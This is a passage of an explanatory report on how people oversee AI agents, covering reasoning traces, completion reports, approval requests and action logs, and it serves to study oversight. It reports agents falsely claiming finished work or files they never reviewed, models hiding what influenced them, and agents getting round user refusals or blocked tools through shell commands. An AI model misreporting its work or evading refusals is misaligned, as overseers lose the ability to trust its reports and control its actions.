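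Even someone who reads every word can't catch a mistake that the text leaves out. Researchers have studied such omissions in the reasoning that models write before they act and in the reports they write afterwards.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted hints into the reasoning of three models. The models processed the hints as if they had written the text themselves. Across 45,000 samples, the hints reliably changed the models' answers, but when the researchers asked what had influenced an answer, the models systematically failed to acknowledge the hint.

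The effect on answers means that reasoning text isn't merely added after a decision, so a user who reads it may learn something about what the model will do next. The models' denials, however, cast doubt on the explanations an agent gives when asked afterwards, including the reasons Tang and colleagues obtained from Operator. Other experiments have found models that gave biased answers without mentioning the bias, or wrote harmless-looking reasoning while doing something harmful. So an alarming sentence in the text is a good reason to stop the agent, but the absence of one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

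False completion reports are easier to prove, because researchers can compare them with the action log. In a Gmail task described in *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query allowance without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. In a Spotify task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the songs the user wanted but gave up on the removals, and reported only the additions. The researchers picked these cases from a benchmark that puts agents under pressure, so the cases don't show how common such reports are. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests.

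In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do this without any such pressure. They asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, for example to check a billing service for security problems. The files fitted within each model's limits, and the researchers did not tamper with the tools. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the agent, which is a generous standard for a review.

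The agents left at least one file completely unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). They claimed to have reviewed everything in 409 of these incomplete runs and didn't disclose the gap in another 213. So 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file.

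The study covers one kind of work, and another AI model judged what each report had claimed, so we can't assume that 80% of reports about booked tables or paid bills are misleading. But the agents faced no obstacle and had no instruction to deceive, and the prompt asked them to say what their review had covered. Developers have recorded the problem in their own models too. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found when GPT-5.6 did coding work, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents (agents it gives parts of a task to) without checking them.

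Users also complain about this. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' accounts of agent failures and puts 10.3% of them in a category for agents that misrepresented their own actions. In one account, an agent claimed to have updated 15 files, but the user later found that it had missed one. People who write about failures online aren't a representative sample, and they can describe only the false reports they noticed.

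### Would a live watcher notice a false report?

What people catch depends on what is false. Gemini's report was false in this case, and someone watching the Gmail inbox would have seen that the emails were still there, but someone who read only the report would not have known.

Watching helps less when the agent did everything it mentions but was wrong about the effect. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". The changes were on a different branch, or line of development, from the one the user's request depended on. Another agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings, but the page still loaded only 100.

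A user could have watched either agent from start to finish and seen every step succeed. To catch the error, they would have needed to know how the rest of the project worked. Overstated success made up 69% of the unfaithful claims in that study, and the largest group of these overstated how complete the work was.

### When narration catches a mistake early

Narration works best for catching misunderstood requests. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel "Friday's booking", meaning a restaurant, and the agent writes that it is looking for the hotel's cancellation page. The user knows which booking they meant, so they can spot the mistake without judging a long explanation or knowing anything about computers. One clear sentence is enough, if it appears before the agent cancels anything.

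In the Sidecar experiment, six people discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One realised from Sidecar what kind of game the agent was building, decided they might want something else and intervened. Without Sidecar, the same person had understood what the agent was doing only when they saw the finished interface. Another stopped the agent because of a warning that it had departed from the request.

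Some agents in the dark patterns study also wrote down useful evidence before making a mistake. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a box for sharing personal information was already ticked, but left it that way. One of them explained that it was ticked, "so I don't need to interact with that one". Claude 3.7 also noticed a duplicate item in the cart and went to checkout anyway. A user who read either remark could have corrected the agent in a few seconds.

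Agents didn't reliably provide such clues. Tang and colleagues tested six agents, and none explicitly recognised more than six of the 16 dark patterns. The agents avoided many of the others by accident, for instance by choosing the first item at a reasonable price. An agent can't use its narration to warn the user about a trick it hasn't noticed.

This limits what narration can do about prompt injection. If an agent wrote "Sending your resignation letter", almost every user would notice the problem. But an agent that treats the attacker's instructions as part of its task might describe the step as "Completing the email request". The user would then have to open the message to find out what was wrong.

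### How developers fit watching around other checks

Programmers have more experience supervising agents than most people, and they seem to rarely watch them live. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. Most never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning during a run, and those who did usually skimmed it.

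They put more effort into what they did before and after the agent worked. Before giving an agent a task, some wrote standing instructions or listed things it must never delete. Many then planned the task with the agent, dividing it into small parts they could test separately. When the agent had finished, they reviewed its output, which was the form of oversight they talked about most.

Dhanorkar and colleagues think developers may have watched so little because the tasks were small. If an agent needs only a minute to write one function, its user can wait and read the result. This wouldn't work for an agent that sends emails or pays bills, since the user would see the mistake only after the email or payment had gone out. It may also work less well on longer tasks, which the developers in the study seldom delegated.

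When they did watch a run, they often relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run, which could mean that the agent had lost track of the task. Correcting the agent halfway through was difficult. One developer found that an agent rarely recovered after new instructions, so the developer would stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Catching a misunderstanding in the first minute is therefore much more useful than catching it in the twentieth, even if nothing irreversible has happened.

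The developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed finished work, including relying on plans and passing tests. One who relied on the plan said, "I don't care what it does in between." That is risky because agents' accounts of their work often differ from their logs.

Many people skimmed the code changes and the agent's explanation to check whether they matched. This can reveal when an agent did something different from what it claims, but it may miss errors when the explanation and the code are wrong in the same way.

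Developers also trusted agents more on subjects they knew less about. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit", though he admitted he was "not a judge of Go".

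## Do approval requests sharpen attention or wear it out?

Developers who rarely watch an agent live still have to respond when it stops and asks for permission. The agent chooses when to ask, names an action and waits for an answer. The user can do other work until the request comes and then knows what to judge. Because the agent waits, a user who reads the request slowly delays the work but doesn't lose money.

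In the earlier formula, the user's presence hardly matters, since an absent user only delays the action, and timely action is close to certain. But there is a new first condition, which is that the agent has to ask. The user then still has to read the request and recognise that something is wrong with it.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agents they examined use approval requests. They note that a single programming job, such as reorganising login code, can trigger dozens of them.

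### Operator's 13 errors

Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI ran the model on 100 requests of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. In those five cases, the model emailed the wrong person, removed email labels in bulk twice, set the wrong date on a medication reminder, and ordered the wrong item from a restaurant.

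OpenAI then trained the model to ask before finalising anything that affects the outside world. The model's 92% rate of asking when it should, mentioned earlier, comes from a test of 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI says these confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

The 92% is how often the agent asks for approval, but the 90% reduction in risk also depends on how often users then notice the error. OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at 90%, and it reports no test of whether users noticed errors. If errors are equally common and harmful whether or not the agent asks, users would have to stop about 98% of the errors they were shown to cut the risk by 90% (0.92 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90). If they stopped half, the risk would fall by 46%.

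How many mistakes users stop probably depends on how the request is worded. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator names an email's recipient and asks whether to send it, so a user has a fair chance of spotting a wrong recipient. In the earlier Gmail example, a user can't tell from the request whether Operator has selected the right emails. The medication error would be easy to catch if the request included the date, and nearly impossible if it only asked whether to save the reminder.

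The 92% figure also doesn't account for unnecessary questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100% but be too tedious to use. OpenAI doesn't report how often Operator asked when it didn't need to, so it is unclear how many unnecessary requests a user had to answer for each useful one.

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent asked for approval in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have, compared with 90.8% and 92.1% for two versions of Operator. It called the new figure an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The rate was higher for the most serious actions, at 100% for financial transactions and for changes to who can open a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. In eight manual tests of tasks with a high risk of leaking private data, the agent never mistakenly shared any without asking. If those results carry over to real use, the agent will rarely fail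 to ask before making a payment or sending an important email, so oversight of those actions will depend mostly on whether the person reads the request.

### What a 97% approval rate can't show

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less scrutiny as they accumulate. Much of the evidence for it comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the figure was 97% by August 2026. Anthropic argues that a rate this high suggests many users are approving by reflex.

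A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of which are bad. A careful user who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%, but so does a careless user who refuses 30 harmless requests and approves every bad one. If only five requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% and look even more careless by this measure.

Most requests probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic accepts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by Anthropic customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because a better model makes fewer requests that deserve a refusal.

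To tell careful users from careless ones, researchers need to plant a request they know is bad. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

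This is much better evidence of careless approval than the 97%, but it has weaknesses. Anthropic published the result, which favours an automated reviewer, to support making that product the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a mistake wouldn't have harmed them, and checking less was arguably sensible. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the testers who reached 50 prompts resembled the others. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so part of the drop from 17% to 5% could reflect who those testers were rather than the effect of repetition.

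The early figure is in some ways more troubling than the decline. Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands before they had seen many prompts. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of those approvals. The testers may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, failed to understand the command, or assumed that nothing bad could happen in a test.

OpenAI's 90% figure depends heavily on users stopping the errors they are asked to confirm. If Operator's users had stopped errors at the testers' average rate, confirmations would have prevented about one error in eight (0.92 × 0.136), instead of nine in ten. That estimate is unfair to household users, who can understand "send this email to Anna" more easily than a programmer can understand a long command. An agent booking a restaurant may also ask only once, so fatigue has little chance to build up.

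### What experience does

People who use Claude Code more give it more freedom but also interrupt it more often. In sessions up to early 2026, new users let it run with every action approved automatically about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of work), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

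Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with beginners approving each step and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users simply stop caring. The Decoder, a technology news site, took a less favorable view, reporting that these users "don't intervene much more often".

The figures fit several explanations. Someone who approves each step can correct the agent by refusing a request, so they have less need to interrupt. Turns without permission stops may also last longer, leaving more time to interrupt. People who dislike the agent may quit before their 750th session, so experienced users may differ from beginners in more than experience. In Anthropic's sample of interruptions, only 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the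 agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic didn't measure how many harmful actions either group stopped.

Programmers describe something closer to the usual meaning of fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

| What practitioners said | Share |
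|---|---|
| They pay close attention to permissions | 70.1% |
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They refuse blanket permission and want to be asked each time | 22.4% |

More people claimed to pay close attention than claimed to read the requests carefully, which is a reason to think both figures are too high. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people became less careful than admitted it. One interviewee was quite worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept being similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

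Fatigue explains only part of this. People also sensibly relaxed when the agent worked in an isolated environment where it could do little damage. Some approved requests without much thought because of a deadline, even if they had seen few that day. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since an agent that learns from a hurried user's clicks might wrongly infer that the user wants fewer requests.

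### When people switch the questions off

Fatigue can also lead people to turn off the requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or had flaws that would let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. Some reports involved both.

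The reports show how such damage happens but not how likely it is. The 80 cases are 28% of the total, close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start with the checks bypassed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the reports cover 13 agents and a longer period, but their similarity shows why the reports can't establish that automatic approval makes damage more likely. People also have little reason to post about a disaster that an approval request prevented.

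A user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection to clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had meant to permit one harmless job, but the setting also allowed every deletion that came after it.

### Why familiar warnings stop working

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequences. Someone who has approved 50 requests and seen nothing go wrong learns that requests can be dismissed safely, and starts answering them without reading them. This differs from the vigilance decrement because nobody overlooks a request that blocks their work, but answering it can become as automatic as pressing the button in a train cab.

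Researchers studied this question in other software long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises three of their findings. Felt and colleagues found that few people paid attention to or understood the permissions that phone apps requested at installation. Böhme and Köpsell found that people tended to accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. In a large field study of browser security warnings, Akhawe and Felt found that a warning's effectiveness depended strongly on its design.

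The last two findings suggest that making important requests look different from routine ones could slow habituation. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of programmers said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. But they have to notice the difference first. If a request to delete a database arrives in the same grey box as 40 requests to run a test, a user may approve it before reading what it would do.

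A distinctive design works only while it stays rare. If the agent puts a red border around every request that changes a file, programmers will see red borders all day and learn to ignore them. Adding a delay, or making people type a phrase such as the name of the folder to delete, would prevent a reflex click, but people can also learn to type a phrase without thinking.

### Would fewer requests be safer?

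If attention is limited, an agent that asks about everything may be less safe than one that asks selectively. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument by comparing a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. The second may be less safe, contrary to what most people would expect, because each routine question leaves the person with less attention for dangerous actions.

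The catch rates from Anthropic's testers allow a rough estimate. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions in a session, and five of them, all near the end, are dangerous. If the agent asks about every action and the user stops 5% of the dangerous ones, the user stops 0.25 dangerous actions on average. If it asks about only the 40 riskiest actions, which include four of the dangerous ones, and the user stops 17% of those four, the average is 0.68. The user stops more than twice as many dangerous actions in the second case, even though the agent takes the fifth without asking.

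The benefit depends on choosing the right 40. If those 40 included only one dangerous action, the average would fall to 0.17, which is worse than asking about everything. Even in the good case, more than four of the five dangerous actions still go through on average.

Developers have mostly accepted the argument. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. These companies sell agents, and customers prefer agents that interrupt them less, so the companies' agreement isn't independent evidence.

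*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some relied on a model to review actions, and some wrote rules in advance about which kinds of consequence to allow, forbid or be asked about. The researchers counted overreach, meaning actions that went beyond what the task required.

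The people who wrote rules blocked less overreach overall than those who reviewed each action. They saw fewer requests about overreach but approved more of them. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran in their group. Their rules decided little in advance, since 114 of the 140 required the agent to ask at the time.

The approval rate may be higher partly because people who were most worried about a kind of action could forbid it in advance, which left more lenient people to answer the requests. That can't explain why the group blocked less overreach in total. Getting fewer requests didn't make people more careful, perhaps because those who had already written rules felt that they had dealt with the risk.

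### Approving a command, a plan or an effect

The content of an approval request may matter as much as its frequency. The command in this table comes from Zhong and colleagues, and the other examples are illustrative.

| What the user approves | Example | What the user can judge | What the user may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command | Run "python3 setup.py" | Whether such a command belongs in the task | Everything the script does |
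| A plan | Find duplicate invoices, list them, then delete the older copies | Whether the agent has understood the request | Whether the agent will carry out the plan correctly |
| A stated effect | Delete 214 files, three of them outside the project | Whether the result is acceptable | Effects that the statement leaves out |

A command can look much more or much less dangerous than it is. Zhong and colleagues show a request from OpenAI's coding agent Codex with a dense script that chains several commands together but only replaces one word in one file. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that script run. Similarly, a request to build a program doesn't show that a malicious component will read the user's login keys during the build. Even a well-rested expert who read these requests in full couldn't tell which were safe. Attributing the resulting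 approvals to fatigue would blame users for missing something they couldn't see.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of single permission requests. The same users can evidently say no when they have something they can evaluate. A plan arrives before the work begins, uses ordinary language, and concerns a goal that the user knows better than the agent does.

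The gap doesn't show that people examine plans 13 times as carefully. A programmer may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. Approving a plan also doesn't settle its details. Someone who agrees to "delete the older copies" hasn't checked which copies the agent considers older.

Stating a command's effects fills that gap if the software can determine them reliably. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area. The agent runs its commands without asking about each one, and the user later sees which files it added, changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to keep the changes. YoloFS records these effects directly, so it doesn't have to infer them from the command or rely on the agent's account.

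In 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents that could inspect the effects of their commands noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes remained in the temporary area, where a user could still reject them. These results don't show whether a person would have spotted the damage in those three by reading a list of changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interacted with the user less.

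This approach is also limited for browser agents because some of their actions can't be undone. Software can hold back a change to a file, but it can't take back a password the agent has already read, so YoloFS still asks for approval before an agent accesses sensitive files. Sent emails and completed payments can't be undone either, so the agent has to show the user the finished draft or the exact payee and amount before it acts. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests also state whether and how the user can undo the action, so that people can focus on the actions they can't undo.

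Actions that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. Suppose a user lets an agent share a folder with a contractor on Monday and move the payroll file into that folder on Tuesday. The contractor can then see everyone's salary. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. A good approval request on Tuesday would list who can open the folder. The text of a request can also be misleading, so that the user approves one thing and the agent does another.

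### What a refusal stops

Even a user who reads and refuses a request may prevent less than they think. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex while fixing a fault. After a while, the agent stopped asking but kept working. The programmer felt it had found a way round the refusals and couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set.

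Agents often look for another way to do a task after a refusal, and that is usually what the user wants. If an agent can't install one tool, it can use another. But Zhong and colleagues found reports in which the software blocked an agent's built-in tool from reading or deleting a file, yet the agent could still do so with a shell command.

Refusing an approval request blocks one action, but the user may have meant to rule out an outcome. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose which of the two to block. For example, a user could refuse access to a file of passwords but let the agent look for another solution, or could forbid anything that requires a password.

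## Can a person review a long action log?

The programmer who couldn't tell whether Codex had found a way around their refusals could also check the action log. Unlike live narration, the log doesn't change while someone reads it, but it can be very long.

An agent that takes one action every five seconds for eight hours produces a log of 5,760 entries. A user who spends ten seconds on each entry needs 16 hours to read them all, twice as long as the agent worked. If the agent runs every night, a user who reads for eight hours a day gets through only half of each log before the next one arrives.

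A reviewer can easily check an entry such as "clicked Next" in ten seconds, but needs longer to check whether the account number in a payment form matches the one on the invoice.

### Why errors are hard to see in a log

In the baggage experiments, people often missed the tools when one image in a hundred contained one. A single wrong entry among the 5,760 would be far rarer.

The wrong entry may also look fine by itself. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that had to count the films shared by two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but skipped *Demon Slayer*, which the table listed in tenth place, and counted the next film as part of the top ten. As a result, the final count at step 19 was five films instead of six. The text of step 16 looks odd only when a reader compares it with the table from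 step 12.

An agent's mistake can go unnoticed for many steps. In a case from *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), an agent built on the model Kimi-K3 failed to open an order history at step 3 and kept building on the mistake. The error surfaced only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

Some errors leave no entry in the log because they are things the agent didn't do. If an agent never scrolls down to the cheaper ticket, its log contains a series of correct clicks and the correct price of the more expensive one. To notice the omission, a reader needs their own idea of what the task required.

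### Three tasks at once with a full log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's browser agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used AI agents before.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. They could read the agent's text and screenshots, watch its browser live, or take over. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists, and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

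The person with the wrong food order had ordered garlic puffs and fries with the pizza. The log listed all three items as added to the cart, and the person believed it, but the cart held only two. Because the log was wrong, reading it more carefully wouldn't have revealed the error, but a glance at the cart would have.

Most of the wrong recipe lists were wrong because the agent hadn't scrolled down to a section of appetizers, even though the section's heading was visible on the screen. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made up an estimate. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

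The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people noticed this. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment, which slightly favours watching live.

These failure rates measure how the person and the agent did together, not how well people read logs. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors. Some people also saw a problem and didn't correct it. One noticed that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway, and another thought five of six recipes was good enough.

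### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays of the log by hand. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second was a written answer with citations, where underlined phrases opened the supporting screenshots. The third listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum membership didn't need to include guests.

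People saw finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also say they lacked the information to tell, and the researchers counted that response as right for some tasks.

| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
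| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The accuracy figures for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments, so only six judgments separate the best display from the worst. Each display had its own tasks, and only two of them had wrong answers. The list of requirements may have done best because the errors in its tasks were easier to find, or because people spent longer on it. Eight of the 12 people had taken part in the first study and already knew the agent.

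People's explanations are more informative than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this, because a plan like "Open the aquarium's website, find the prices, multiply by four visits" is sensible even if the agent uses the wrong price.

But people also struggled when a display left out the process. They went back to the original log eight times when using the list of requirements, four times with the flowchart, and twice with the citations. On average, they ranked the original log best for checking an answer but liked it least.

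### Faster and surer, but no more accurate

The third study tested a combined design on 12 new people. The design kept the full log and added the requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshot. Icons showed whether each requirement was met, contradicted or unknown. Each person judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary log, with about five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

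| Measure | Ordinary log | New design | Effect size (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, divided by the typical spread of the results and adjusted slightly for small samples. People who caught an error took 41 seconds less on average with the new design, and their times typically varied by about 62 seconds, so g is roughly minus two-thirds. The minus sign means they took less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, whether g is positive or negative.

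The new design saved some time, and people made 37 correct judgments out of 48 with it, compared with 35 with the old one. Based on the published averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either design, so the improvement came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

With 12 people, even the large effects are uncertain. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For accuracy, it runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the design could have made people noticeably worse or much better. The interval for the time saving includes zero, and the one for false confidence barely excludes it, starting at 0.01. The researchers also compared several subgroups, which makes it more likely that one would show a large effect by chance.

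The false confidence is still worth taking seriously, because when the agent's log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the new design showed a green tick beside it. The tick made the agent's own mistake look as if it had been checked.

The study may also have underestimated the design's benefit. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which would reduce any difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

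### Can another model find the error?

An AI model can read a log much faster than a person can. To test how well models review logs, researchers give a model the log of a failed run and ask it to name the step that caused the failure. Deng and colleagues define that step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

The DeFA method first maps which earlier steps each step took information from. A model then marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and picks the decisive one. If the log is long, the model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others.

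Deng and colleagues tested DeFA on the 184 failed runs in Who&When and on 300 text runs from the newer Who&When Pro. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar test built from 204 failed runs by agents that operate a computer through its screen. The table gives the share of runs in which a model named exactly the right step.

| Test | One model reads the log in one go | Best method tested |
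|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 15–18% | 53% |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | 68–72% | 80% |
| CUADebug, 144 runs by a Claude agent | 21–24% | 29% |

The high scores on Who&When Pro probably have a lot to do with how it was built. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept the runs that then failed. This gives a reliable answer key, but an inserted error may stand out more than one the agent made itself. Real logs can also contain several errors. In TRAIL, a set described in *CatchBench* (2026), people marked 841 errors in 148 logs, an average of nearly six per log.

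Requiring an exact match may be too strict if a person is going to read the surrounding entries anyway. On Who&When, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the exact step in only 15% of runs when it read the log in one go, but it came within three steps in 73%. DeFA, with the same model, came within three steps in 69%, so it was no better than the simple method at finding the right part of the log.

How useful it is to get within a few steps of an error depends on the length of the log. In a run with ten steps, someone who always guessed the fifth would be within three steps of most errors without reading anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares a model with this kind of guessing on 143 TRAIL logs, which have about 32 steps each. The model, given each step's name, status and attributes, never found the exact step and came within two steps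 in 18% of logs. Always guessing the middle found the exact step in 10% of logs from research tasks and 3% of those from programming tasks.

That model was GPT-4o, which is old, so the result doesn't show what the best models can do now. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reported that better models of the time also did poorly on the benchmark, with the best scoring 11%. It is still worth comparing any new tool with blind guessing, because an accuracy figure means little without that baseline.

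People do much better than the models on the CUADebug runs. Two annotators working independently agreed on the exact step in 85.8% of cases, whereas the best automated method matched the agreed answer in 29.2% of the Claude agent's runs. The annotators seem to have had the tool's proposals to check, which may have made agreement easier. The automated methods also used models from 2025 or early 2026. Still, the gap suggests that the logs contained enough evidence for a person with time to find the step.

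An imperfect diagnosis can still help. Zhang and colleagues had the agent retry its failed tasks from just before the error. It completed 14% of them without a diagnosis, 28% with a machine diagnosis, and 32% with a human one.

### Knowing that something went wrong

These tests leave out the hardest part of a user's job, which is working out whether last night's log contains an error at all. In the tests, the model is given a run that is already known to have failed.

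Suppose a model has an 80% chance of flagging the one bad entry among 5,760, and also flags 1% of the good ones. The user gets about 58 false alarms. At two minutes each, checking them takes just under two hours, far less than the 16 hours needed to review the whole log. But the model has a one in five chance of missing the real error, and even if it flags the error, a user who has already dismissed 50 false alarms may well dismiss it too.

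Even the verdict that a run failed can be wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that automatic scoring had marked as failures and found that 15.3% had been marked wrongly. In most of those cases, the agent had done the task in a way the scoring didn't recognise.

An agent can also reach the right answer through a faulty process. *Annotrace* (2026) describes a run that anyone would count as a success if they saw only its answer, but the run included eight wasted search cycles and a verification that the agent's own reasoning contradicted. The same faults might lead to a wrong answer next time.

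Neither a person nor a machine can find evidence that the log doesn't contain. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites the work behind *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), in which methods for locating errors improved by up to 76.5% when they had the full log, including each agent's inputs, instead of only its outputs. Organisations that used ChatGPT agent would have had much less than even the outputs, because OpenAI's compliance logs held only the conversation. Screenshots may also be getting scarcer. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* notes that leading agents prefer typed commands when they can use them, and then produce few or no screenshots.

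### What a summary leaves out

Most users will read a summary instead of the log. A summary is useful because it leaves out detail, but it may leave out details the user needs. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies wanted to know which sources the agent had used, what it had looked for and not found, and which options it had passed over. A summary of the agent's actions can easily omit all of these. One participant pointed out that they could check particular facts, but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

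An agent's summary of its own work is also unreliable because agents often claim to have reviewed files they never opened. Having a separate model write the summary avoids some of these false claims, but if that model reads only the log, it will also report three items in the cart.

Suppose the summary of an overnight run is "Paid 14 invoices, total $6,210". The user can compare it with the bank's list of payments, which doesn't depend on the agent's report. They can then trace a payment back through the log to where the agent got the account number. Zhang and colleagues' annotators also worked backward, first confirming what had gone wrong at the end, then finding the earliest step that introduced the mistake.

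Neither check would reveal a fifteenth invoice that the agent never opened. For that, the user has to count the invoices in the inbox.

### How much does a random sample show?

A user could also read some entries chosen at random, including ones that the summary doesn't mention. If a share p of the entries is bad, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is about

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

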